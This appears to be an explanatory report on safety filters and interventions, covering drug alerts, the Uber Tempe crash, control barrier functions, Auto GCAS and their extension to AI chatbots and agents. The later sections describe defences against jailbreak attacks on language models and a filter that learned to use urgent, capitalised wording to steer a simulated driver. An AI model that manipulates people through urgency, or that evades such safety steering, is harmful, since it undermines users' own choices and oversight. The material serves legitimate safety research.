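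This assumes that the people who switch the system off face the same dangers as everyone else. If they are mostly fast drivers who trigger it often because they often get into danger, the strict system may do better with fewer than 10 per cent of them switching off. The designers of Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground, gave high priority to avoiding needless activations.

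The calculation also assumes that the system acts by itself. A system that only warns people can become useless even while switched on, because they can start ignoring it.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software in many hospitals warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, but doctors can usually override the alert. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and estimated that doctors override 90 per cent of these alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and put the figure at about 80 per cent, though their review is a preprint that had not passed peer review. Rates in the studies they reviewed ranged from 55 to 96 per cent, so neither average is a reliable guide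 to the rate at a particular hospital.

Many of these overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covers 23 studies of several kinds of alert, in which reviewers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate. At the teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), the software issued 38,409 "very severe" alerts over about three years, and prescribers overrode 88 per cent of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of cases. One combination of blood thinners produced half of all the alerts. The software checked for interactions over too long a period and ignored facts about the patient, such as heart readings, that the prescriber could consider.

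The larger worry is that doctors who have correctly dismissed fifty alerts will dismiss the fifty-first without reading it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes overriding as a habit that false alarms can create, and the same habit could lead people to approve an AI agent's risky steps without reading the prompts. The evidence for this "alert fatigue" is weaker than the high override rates suggest. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to measure fatigue, by counting alerts. They argue that if fatigue caused the overrides, doctors would override every kind of alert at similar rates. To detect fatigue, they suggest looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline.

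Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts matters. In a British study summarised in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode alerts at higher rates than those who received fewer than 10. However, the study relied partly on self-reports and compared different nurses at one point in time, so busier or more dangerous wards could explain the result.

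It is also unclear how much harm the alerts prevent. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight studies with control groups, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14 per cent lower with alerts, but the uncertainty ranged from a 44 per cent reduction to a 34 per cent increase. Cutting needless alerts would improve such a system only if the remaining ones prevented real harm.

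More information about the patient may improve alerts more than a stricter threshold would. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts that appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted 63 per cent of these alerts overall, but only 40 per cent when the patient had already received such a drug and about 96 per cent when the patient had not. This difference suggests that they were reading the alerts and using what they knew. Taking the patient's history into account could probably improve these alerts further.

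### The Uber crash in Tempe

Trying too hard to avoid false alarms is also dangerous. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that Uber had programmed the car to delay its response to emergencies because it worried that the software would manoeuvre violently to avoid hazards that weren't there. When avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, the software waited for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over.

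The car did not alert the operator when this delay began. In Horvitz's terms, Uber chose to rely on the person in the middle range but did not have the car ask the operator anything.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed. As a result, it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The delay took up one of those seconds. Even then the software didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if braking could prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

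Simple arithmetic suggests that removing the delay alone would have made little difference. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 miles per hour. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so the car needed almost 27 metres to stop. Braking that hard immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour and given her a much better chance of surviving. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at around 35 miles per hour.

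Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber had arranged to disable it whenever Uber's self-driving software was on. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the braking system working. The car avoided her in 17 of them, usually by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The real system might have done worse, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result.

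The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. Uber's delay made sense only if she was watching the road, a job that Fitts and colleagues had warned people do badly. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's system available.

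### What the formula leaves out

A lower threshold wouldn't have helped the car in Tempe for most of those 5.6 seconds, because its software didn't predict a collision. The formula takes p as given, so it works properly only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that harm follows in about 1 per cent of the cases where the software gives a probability of 1 per cent.

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a threshold calculated from costs can fail when the probabilities are inaccurate. It used a similar formula to decide when an assistant should offer help with coding, writing and daily life. With a model's raw probabilities, a fixed threshold of 50 per cent caught 92 per cent of the cases in which help was wanted, and 28 per cent of the offers were needless. The cost-based threshold caught only 39 per cent of those cases, and 40 per cent of the offers were needless.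 Being stricter should at least have reduced the needless offers, so the probabilities must have been poor. After training improved the estimates, the full cost-based method caught 99 per cent of the cases, and 23 per cent of its offers were needless. Other AI models did most of the judging, although they agreed with human judges about 89 per cent of the time.

Checking calibration is much harder for rare dangers. If one situation in 100,000 is dangerous, engineers need to record about a million situations to see ten dangerous ones, and a new road layout or software update may make the old records misleading. A simulator can generate more dangerous situations, but only the kinds its designers thought of.

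People can also disagree about L and C. In the example of the two systems, the sensitive one is better only if L is more than about 521 times C. Someone who thought that preventing the harm was worth 400 needless interventions would prefer the strict system even if nobody switched anything off. Measuring injuries and delays can narrow such a disagreement, but part of it is about how much people should put up with to protect someone. L and C can also change from moment to moment. Fu and colleagues assumed that such values stay constant, but acknowledged that a missed offer of help matters more near a deadline. A tenth false alarm in one morning is probably worse than the first, because it wears away the user's trust.

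Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. The driver feels the jolt when a car brakes needlessly, but a pedestrian may be hurt if it fails to brake. Suppose L is 1,000C in total, but only 200C of it would fall on the driver. A driver who considered only their own harm would set the threshold at about 0.5 per cent, five times the threshold that counts everyone's harm. Letting users choose their own settings, as LookOut did, is therefore much harder to defend for brakes than for a calendar.

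When the harm would fall only on the person making the choice, the formula can err toward too much intervention. The alert sailor heading into a storm had a one-in-fifty chance of drowning, which is twenty times a threshold of 0.1 per cent, so her autopilot should turn the boat around unless C includes the wrong done by overruling an informed adult. Mill would have refused to include that wrong in the calculation, because he held that her own good could never justify forcing her. Anyone who agrees with him must first decide whether the system is ever allowed to overrule her, and only then use the formula to decide when.

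## How a system can change a person's action as little as possible

The cost formula can determine when a car should step in, but not how hard it should brake or what happens to the driver's own steering. Engineers handle this with a safety filter, which in a car receives the driver's steering and pedal commands and passes them on unchanged or altered. To build one, engineers need a definition of failure, a way to calculate whether failure is still avoidable, and a rule for altering the commands.

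### Can the car still stop?

The failure set contains the situations that must never occur. For a car heading towards a wall, these are all positions at or past the wall. The state x describes what matters for the car's motion, here its distance d from the wall and its speed v. A margin function ℓ(x) measures how far the state is from failure, which in this example is d.

Distance alone is a poor guide, though. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 metres per second squared, a car 30 metres from the wall can stop in time from 5 metres per second but not from 25. An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, call this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

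The filter therefore needs a second quantity, the safety value V(x). This is the smallest margin the car will have at any time from now on, provided that it does everything possible to avoid failure. In mathematical terms, it is the maximum, over all possible ways of driving, of the minimum of ℓ over all future times. With a wall ahead, the best way of driving is full braking. If b is the maximum braking, the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so

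V = d − v²/(2b).

At 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall, with b = 8, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so V is 5 metres. The car can still avoid the wall if V is positive, but not if V is negative, in which case the size of V is how many metres too long the stopping distance is.

Few real problems have such a simple formula, but a computer can calculate V by working backwards from the failure set. V(x) is the smaller of the current margin and the V of the best state the car can reach in the next instant. In continuous time this rule becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, so engineers call these values Hamilton–Jacobi safety values. Exact calculation is practical only for small problems. With 100 values per variable, a table for distance and speed has 10,000 entries, while a table for six variables has a trillion. For larger problems researchers usually train a neural network to approximate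 V, but they lose the proof of safety that an exact answer provides.

### Acting late and acting slightly

The simplest rule for altering commands is the last-resort filter. It leaves the driver in full control while V(x) is above zero. When V(x) reaches zero, it ignores the driver and follows a fallback policy, which here is full braking. Auto GCAS, the fighter aircraft system, is a last-resort filter.

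Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, proposed a human-centred filter that starts earlier and does less. At each step it chooses the input u that is closest to the person's own input, subject to

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x).

Here u is the input that reaches the car, such as a steering angle and a brake pressure. Q(x, u) is the safety value of applying that input for one step and then doing everything possible to avoid failure. V(x) is the highest value of Q(x, u) over all available inputs, so Q never exceeds V. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of the safety value that must remain after each step.

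If V is 5 metres and γ is 0.8, V can't fall below 4 metres after one step, 3.2 after two or 2.56 after three. V can shrink but never reach zero, so the car never hits the wall. Engineers call a quantity used this way a control barrier function. While V is positive, the filter always permits at least one input, because the best available input keeps Q equal to V. Once V is negative, no input satisfies the rule, and the system can only brake fully to soften the impact, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe.

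Suppose that both filters run ten times a second and the driver is coasting at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall. Without braking, the car would cover 2 metres in the next tenth of a second, and V would fall from 5 metres to 3. The last-resort filter does nothing yet, since 3 is above zero. The human-centred filter with γ = 0.8 requires V to be at least 4 metres. Each metre per second squared of braking raises V by about a quarter of a metre, so the filter brakes at about 4 metres per second squared, half the car's maximum.

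If the driver keeps coasting, the two filters produce quite different stops:

| Time | Last-resort: V | Last-resort: braking | Human-centred: V | Human-centred: braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 m | None | 5 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 3 m | None | 4 m | 4.7 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 1 m | 8.0 m/s² | 3.2 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 8.0 m/s² | 1.6 m | 6.5 m/s² |
| 0.8 s | 1 m | 8.0 m/s² | 0.8 m | 7.1 m/s² |

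The last-resort filter has to act at 0.2 seconds, when V is still 1 metre, because coasting for another tenth of a second would take V to −1. The driver goes instantly from no braking to an emergency stop. The human-centred filter builds up to nearly the same force over about a second. It also stops the driver closer to the wall, within a few centimetres instead of a metre, because it keeps using up a share of whatever margin is left. A designer who wants more room would have to define failure as coming within, say, 2 metres of the wall.

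Suppose the driver is alert and was going to brake fully at 0.2 seconds. The last-resort filter would change nothing, but the human-centred one would already have braked twice unnecessarily. Acting as late as possible and changing as little as possible are therefore different aims. Acting late avoids needless intervention when people were about to deal with the danger themselves, while making only a small change is easier on people who weren't.

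A higher γ makes the filter intervene earlier. At 20 metres per second, a filter with γ = 0.8 starts to act on a coasting driver 35 metres from the wall, half a second before the last-resort filter would act at 25 metres. With γ = 1, it would allow no loss of margin and brake fully a kilometre away. With γ = 0, it would wait until the last step and then make the smallest change that still left the car able to stop. The effect of γ also depends on the length of a step, because keeping 80 per cent of the margin every second is a much looser rule than keeping 80 per cent every tenth of a second.

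### Blending two people's steering, one of them a machine

"Closest to the person's input" also needs a definition. A car has a wheel and pedals, and somebody must decide how many degrees of steering count as much as a given push on the brake. Searching every combination many times a second takes time, too. A simple shortcut is to search only along a line between the driver's input and the fallback's. If w is the fallback's share, the car receives

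u = (1 − w) × driver's input + w × fallback's input.

In the braking example, the driver isn't braking and the fallback would brake at 8 metres per second squared, so w = 0.5 gives the 4 that the rule requires. This is a form of shared control, in which a person and a machine both contribute to the same command. A fixed w of 0.3 would constantly alter the driver's steering, whereas the filter keeps w at zero until the rule requires more.

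Blending can go badly wrong around obstacles. If the driver swerves left around a fallen tree and the fallback swerves right, the average of the two goes straight into the tree. Simple blending would use that average, whereas the Q rule would reject it. But if the driver's swerve is slightly too weak, the smallest useful change would be a little more steering to the left, which isn't on the line between the driver's input and the fallback's. The search would have to continue towards the fallback and might turn the car right, against the driver's intention.

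### A test with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues compared the two filters in Assetto Corsa, a racing simulator that d'Oleire Uquillas describes in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track* as widely used by serious drivers. Racing is a good test because drivers want to be near the limit, where a cautious filter would constantly interfere. The filter's neural network learned Q by trial and error in the simulator, without any equations for how the car moves.

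The 83 participants drove in three groups, one with no filter, one with the last-resort filter and one with the human-centred filter. Everyone completed three sessions, with the filters switched on only in the second. The human-centred filter also displayed how much it was altering each control. Collisions and leaving the track counted as failures. To measure comfort, Oh and colleagues recorded jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and sudden changes in the control inputs, and asked the drivers how smooth the car felt and how much they felt in control.

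| Measure in the second session | Human-centred filter against no filter | Human-centred filter against last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | Significantly fewer | Fewer, but not significantly |
| Felt control | Lower, but not significantly | Significantly higher |
| Sudden input changes and jerk | No significant difference | Significantly lower |
| Reported smoothness | Lower, but not significantly | Significantly higher |
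| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

Failures with the human-centred filter were close to zero. It also made large changes to the driver's input less often than the last-resort filter, so the car stayed closer to what the driver was trying to do. Counting interventions would not show that difference, because a small correction and a full takeover each count as one.

The recorded inputs and the drivers' answers agree, which is fairly good evidence that the human-centred filter beats the last-resort one on comfort and drivers' sense of control. The reason is less clear, because the human-centred filter both starts earlier and stays near the driver's input. *Safety with Agency* suggests that both contribute to its smoothness. Testing a third filter that waited until the last moment and then made the smallest sufficient change would have separated the two effects.

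Oh and colleagues also claim that their filter doesn't compromise the driver's sense of control compared with no filter. They base this on a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With about 28 people per group on average, a real drop of half a standard deviation would go undetected more than half the time. Drivers without a filter gave the highest average rating for control, so some loss seems likely.

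Toyota Research Institute took part in the research and funded some of it. The larger limitation is that a crash in a simulator hurts nobody, and people may be more or less willing to accept help there than in their own car. The experiment also can't show how many interventions were unnecessary, because nobody knows what each driver would have done in the next half second.

Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) tested a control barrier function on a full-size car while the driver was drifting, which means deliberately making the rear tyres slide. They drew an ellipse around the combinations of sideways angle and turning rate from which the car could still recover, and filtered the driver's commands to keep the car inside it. The car operated safely in a region where it would be unstable without constant correction. This shows that such filters can run on real machinery, but it doesn't show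 whether drivers in general would like them.

### When the safety value is wrong

The theorem that V never reaches zero applies only to the V the computer calculates. In the braking example, V is 5 metres because the computer assumes the brakes can slow the car at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road they might manage only 5 metres per second squared, and the car would need 40 metres to stop. The true V would then be −10 metres, but the filter would still calculate 5 and let the driver continue. Always assuming poor brakes would avoid this but cause needless braking on dry days.

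A learned value adds errors that are harder to predict. A neural network may be accurate on the corners where it trained and badly wrong on a combination of speed and angle that it rarely met, and it carries no guarantee by itself. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned filters to support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, not hard guarantees, under which a failure can happen only if a stated assumption is false. Near-zero failures over one session of racing are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million miles.

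Other people make V harder to define, because the best that a car can do depends on what they do. The traditional solution is to assume the worst and define V as the result of a game in which the system tries to stay safe while an imaginary opponent, controlling everyone else, tries to cause a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that this often makes machines overcautious. For example, a car that assumed any pedestrian might leap into the road would have to drive very slowly past every bus stop. Engineers therefore limit what the opponent may do, but the safety guarantee no longer holds if a real person goes beyond those limits.

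People decide what belongs in the failure set. In the racing experiment, it contained collisions and departures from the track, so the filter would have resisted a driver who wanted to swerve onto the grass to avoid a spinning car. A simple failure set also treats scraping a barrier and hitting a person as equally unacceptable, whereas the cost formula gives them very different values of L.

The safety value doesn't include probability either. It measures whether failure can still be avoided, regardless of how likely the driver is to avoid it. The filter brakes equally hard for a professional racing driver and a learner who approach the wall at the same speed with their feet off the pedals, although the braking is much more likely to be unnecessary for the professional. A designer could add a prediction of what the driver will do next, but the filter's safety would then depend on that prediction.

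### From drivers to chatbots

Bajcsy and Fisac proposed extending these filters to generative AI. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Advice to use a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may pick a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. A filter that looked ahead would change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

The proposal keeps the same three parts. A fallback policy aims only to avoid disaster. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the person safe after the AI's next reply, and an intervention rule lets that reply through or replaces it. The state now includes the AI's internal representation of the conversation and the person, because what happens next depends on what the person understands and wants.

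Oh and colleagues' filter changes the driver's actions as little as possible, whereas Bajcsy and Fisac's filter changes the AI's output as little as possible, so it protects the AI's freedom rather than the person's. The person keeps control over their own actions but can still lose an answer they asked for. Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, and treat those needs as constraints that nothing may violate. A strict reading of this definition would let the filter withhold sailing advice from the alert sailor who has chosen to sail into a storm.

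Their mathematics does leave room for her choice. The imaginary opponent may use only behaviour that the AI treats as possible, and designers can exclude cases in which someone knowingly does something harmful. The filter would then protect a child who doesn't know about metal in microwaves and leave a well-informed adult alone. If the adult does microwave the metal bowl, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Excluding such cases is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism, although Bajcsy and Fisac present it as an assumption about behaviour.

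Somebody also has to define failure for a conversation. Bajcsy and Fisac list four ways to do so:

- Designers can write rules that apply to everyone.
- The AI can draw on common sense that it learned in training, for example that nobody wants an electric shock.
- A person can state a need, such as avoiding a food that causes a severe allergic reaction.
- The AI can infer an unstated need from someone's behaviour, such as avoiding a subject linked to past trauma.

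The fourth would catch harms that the others miss, but it requires observing the person closely, and the AI may guess wrong. In an anecdotal test of common sense, GPT-4 recognised the danger in a picture of a metal bowl in a microwave and found several possible hazards in a conversation about making popcorn. Recognising a hazard when someone asks about it is easier than noticing it while giving advice.

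They also prove that their filter works if it starts from a safe state, correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed, and encounters only behaviour it allows for. "Safe" here means that the AI never enters a state it classifies as a failure, so the theorem can hold even when a reply hurts someone in a way the AI can't detect.

### Filters for AI agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) builds filters of this kind for AI agents. It starts from the premise that refusing to act can be dangerous. If an AI is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its next command doesn't stop the car.

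In the main test, a language model steered a simulated vehicle past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. The filter was a small language model that had learned by trial and error which actions led to crashes and how to recover. When its recovery policy did all the driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs. GPT-5, with minimal thinking and no special training, did so in 39.5 per cent. A version of the filter with direct access to the vehicle's position and heading succeeded in 85.2 per cent, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in learning the task rather than in reading the scene from text.

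The filter almost never flagged an action as unsafe when the best possible recovery would have worked, but it correctly flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery failed. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimated its ability to recover. For a system that intervenes only when necessary, missing an unsafe action is worse than raising a false alarm, because the system then intervenes too late.

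The shopping test had a cleaner measure of danger, the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The filter kept the cart under $50 in seven of eight trials, and so did GPT-4o without a filter. Eight trials are too few to rank them, but the example shows that the method can transfer to tasks other than driving when the distance from failure can be measured in money.

The third test is the closest to human-first design, because the filter could only advise a driver, who then chose what to do. Another language model played the driver. With no special instructions, this simulated driver reached the goal in 44.9 per cent of runs alone and in 64.2 per cent with the filter's advice. But the filter gave advice at 62.1 per cent of all steps, which few human drivers would tolerate. With a second simulated driver, which followed advice only if it sounded urgent, the filter learned to stress the danger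 and write the recommended action in capital letters. The filter had received the correct action in advance, so the test measured its ability to phrase advice rather than to choose it.

A system that learns to sound urgent can help a driver when a crash is coming, but it can also control the driver without touching the wheel. Bajcsy and Fisac warned that systems that predict people's reactions over many steps could help someone manipulate those people. Measuring how little a filter alters the steering would not detect this influence.

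Like a last-resort filter, these filters switch completely from the agent's action to the fallback's, instead of making the small changes that the racing drivers preferred. Pandya and colleagues also note that training requires a simulator that reliably shows what harm each action leads to, which many kinds of work lack. They add that each filter serves one fixed definition of failure, so a new user with different needs would require a new filter.

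### Measuring distance in a conversation

Other researchers have put the safety value inside the language model. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each token its internal activity forms a long list of numbers called the hidden state. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to separate the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses, and this network plays the role of V. When a response drifts towards the unsafe side, the method makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies a barrier condition, much as the human-centred filter does with a driver's input.

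Tran and colleagues tested the method on four families of models against ten kinds of attack that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. It substantially reduced the attacks' success while preserving the models' performance on general knowledge and mathematics tests, and it calculated its corrections 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method. These results are good evidence that the defence is practical, but they don't prove safety, and Tran and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the learned boundary captures what people mean by unsafe.

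That condition is hard to check. Labels in the training data apply to whole responses, so every token in an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even those in a polite opening sentence. A small change in the model's hidden numbers also does not guarantee a small change in meaning. Unlike a driver, who can feel how much the car has altered the steering, a reader can't tell how far an answer has moved from the one the model would otherwise have given.

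*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) calculates a similar-looking value differently. A trained classifier supplies the margin, and the value is the smallest margin the response will reach if the model continues undisturbed. For the car, this is like assuming that the driver never brakes. The car then crashes whether it starts 30 metres away or 300, so a filter that acted whenever this value was negative would brake at any distance. That may be tolerable for text, where an early correction injures nobody, but it gives up the aim of waiting until the person or the model can no longer recover unaided.

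*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) defines a dialogue's safety margin as its distance from the nearest unsafe dialogue state. This is the right kind of definition, but any such distance depends on how someone chooses to compare conversations. "Use a glass bowl" and "use a metal bowl" differ by one word, but only the metal bowl is dangerous in a microwave. Two long explanations of how to make popcorn may share hardly any words and be equally safe. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring the distance between conversations.

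Written criteria can replace distance for some purposes. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of how AI models handle dangers in everyday conversations with text and images, tells its judges to consider whether the "minimum necessary intervention" is enough to handle the risk. A reply doesn't fail just because it could have been more cautious. If an important fact is unknown, it can be enough to pause clearly until someone has checked it. For example, a chatbot might ask what the popcorn bowl is made of before giving a cooking time. An earlier warning still counts while it applies, but it doesn't excuse a later instruction that makes the dangerous step possible. Judges can apply these criteria to a finished reply, but a filter would have to apply them before each reply, without knowing what the person would do next.

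## Aircraft and cars that wait until a crash is close

Danger is easier to measure in an aircraft than in a conversation, because the terrain is mapped and the aircraft's height above it can be measured. This may be one reason the clearest working example of human-first design is a fighter jet system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot.

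The system prevents accidents in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is disoriented in cloud, distracted, or unconscious after a hard turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says such accidents cause 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the accidents. Older systems only sound a warning. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version of the software, points out that a warning doesn't help a pilot who can't respond to it.

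### Why avoiding needless pull-ups comes first

Auto GCAS has three tenets: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) use these tenets to work out what a version for light aircraft would have to do. The tenets have the same order of priority in the F-16 system, so preventing collisions comes last.

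The first tenet means that the system must not create a new danger. If it can't confirm that the sensors are reporting the aircraft's attitude correctly, it switches itself off, because a pull-up based on a wrong attitude reading could send the aircraft into the ground. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic trim system contributed to two fatal crashes, as a reason why the makers of a safety system have to show both that it prevents accidents and that it rarely causes them.

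Under the second tenet, the system stays out of the way unless a collision is imminent. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, also ranked preventing needless activations above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense even though a needless pull-up is an annoyance and a missed one kills the pilot, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, and it can't save anyone when it is off. Repeated pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot, which is how many of these accidents start. LeClair and colleagues report that private pilots often ignore or disable terrain warnings that go off too often. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, test pilots' trust depended partly on the absence of needless activations and partly on whether the aircraft recovered the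 way a pilot would have flown it.

The drawback of the ranking is that the software does nothing when it can't tell whether a crash is coming, and sometimes the aircraft will crash. The pilot is then no worse off than in an aircraft without the system, but only if pilots don't start flying lower because they expect the system to save them.

### A second and a half

LeClair and colleagues divide an activation into four steps. First, the software detects a threat by predicting one or more paths from the aircraft's position, speed and performance. Second, it chooses an escape manoeuvre and alerts the pilot that it is about to act. They recommend using a light without a sound for this alert, because a sound would be a nuisance whenever the pilot was already about to turn away. Third, the system takes over the controls and warns the pilot with a light and a spoken message. If the aircraft has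 no automatic throttle, the warning also tells the pilot to adjust the power. Fourth, the system ends the manoeuvre once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and the pilot or autopilot resumes flying.

The decision about when to act depends on the time left before even a perfect recovery would fail. Over flat ground, if the aircraft is at height h, is descending at speed s, and would lose a further height r while pulling out, the time left is

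t = (h − r)/s.

Suppose a jet is descending at 100 metres per second and needs 130 metres to pull out. At a height of 430 metres, the pilot has 3 seconds left to begin pulling out, and at 280 metres, 1.5 seconds.

Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who helped develop the system, told Aviation Today that extensive testing had shown 1.5 seconds to be the last point at which an alert pilot could still prevent a crash. The system avoids needless interventions by waiting until an alert pilot would already have acted, so it doesn't have to predict whether the pilot will. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by then, that is strong evidence of a blackout or disorientation, and the system can treat it as an emergency.

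The system can wait this long only if the aircraft is strong enough to pull up hard. If the jet in the example could pull up only gently and needed 300 metres to recover, the system would have to act at 450 metres to keep the same 1.5-second margin. At that height, a pilot who could pull harder would still have had 3.2 seconds left to start the recovery, and might well have been about to do so. Fighters can therefore fly close to the ground without setting the system off. An ordinary civil autopilot has to start earlier because it generally limits its manoeuvres to less than twice the force of gravity.

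Slow aircraft have the advantage of being able to turn in a small space. The F-16's system can only do a wings-level climb, but the civil versions that the FAA VAIL Project describes can climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right. When a straight climb would no longer clear the mountain, the system can still wait if a turn would. In flight tests, LeClair and colleagues found early signs that having several escape routes reduces how hard the aircraft needs to pull.

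The 1.5-second threshold suits trained military pilots. US Air Force flight testers treat a planned dive as routine if it leaves more than 8 seconds, as medium risk below 4, and as high risk below 2.5. Below 1.5 seconds, they require an automatic recovery system that they have tested and trust. LeClair and colleagues warn that nobody has statistically validated the crash probabilities behind these categories. Based on limited flight tests, they judge it acceptable for a system to activate with 4 to 10 seconds left if a civilian pilot is disoriented. An alert civilian could still recover with 8 seconds left, so a system that activated then would sometimes act needlessly, and the pilot's inaction would be weaker evidence that something was wrong.

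### The record in fighters

In one set of F-16 trials, the test aircraft flew for more than 141 hours and made over 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. On the last flight, the pilot flew so low that an engineer on board could see dirt rising from the desert floor, but the collision avoidance system never activated needlessly.

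The Air Force began using it in September 2014. Before the F-35 received the system in 2019, Aviation Today reported that it had saved eight pilots and seven F-16s. By May 2020, more than 600 US F-16s carried the system, and Lockheed Martin claimed in a post that Defence Blog reproduced that it had saved ten pilots and nine aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory has since credited it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the highest count, quoting the head of the manufacturer's Israeli branch as saying it had saved "at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16 aircraft". She was announcing a sale, but each of her figures is only one higher than the Air Force's.

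A save is harder to count than a crash, because somebody has to judge what would have happened without the system. There is little doubt when a pilot has blacked out in a steep dive, but when a pilot begins to pull up just as the system does, analysts have to decide whether the pilot would have been in time. Both the Air Force and the manufacturer would prefer to find that the system was needed, so the lack of crashes is useful as additional evidence. The FAA VAIL Project states that F-16s with the system had no accidents of this kind for more than eight years after it was installed. Changes in training or missions might explain some of that, but both the saves and the lack of crashes suggest that the system prevents accidents.

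Aircraft without the system don't provide a clean comparison either. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16 disappeared off the island's east coast during a night mission, and Taiwan's air force urged the United States to speed up installation of Auto GCAS. FlightGlobal reports in *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* that the older jets have analogue flight controls, so adding the system takes major rewiring and a special computer, and may not be complete until 2028. It is unclear whether Auto GCAS would have saved this pilot, who had reported a computer fault that hid his altitude and flight path and said he was ejecting. The system is designed to do no harm, so it might have switched itself off if the same fault had affected its own data.

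### Why light aircraft still lack it

Flying into terrain kills about 100 people a year in the United States, according to NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System*. NASA says warnings alone have almost eliminated such accidents among large airliners, though not among light aircraft and helicopters. This makes it easier to understand why Boeing told Aviation Today that it had found no economic or safety benefit in the system for its airliners. Boeing also said its philosophy was for pilots to remain in full control during pull-ups. An airliner has two pilots and a strict routine for responding to warnings, whereas a private pilot who becomes disoriented in cloud may be the only person on board who can fly.

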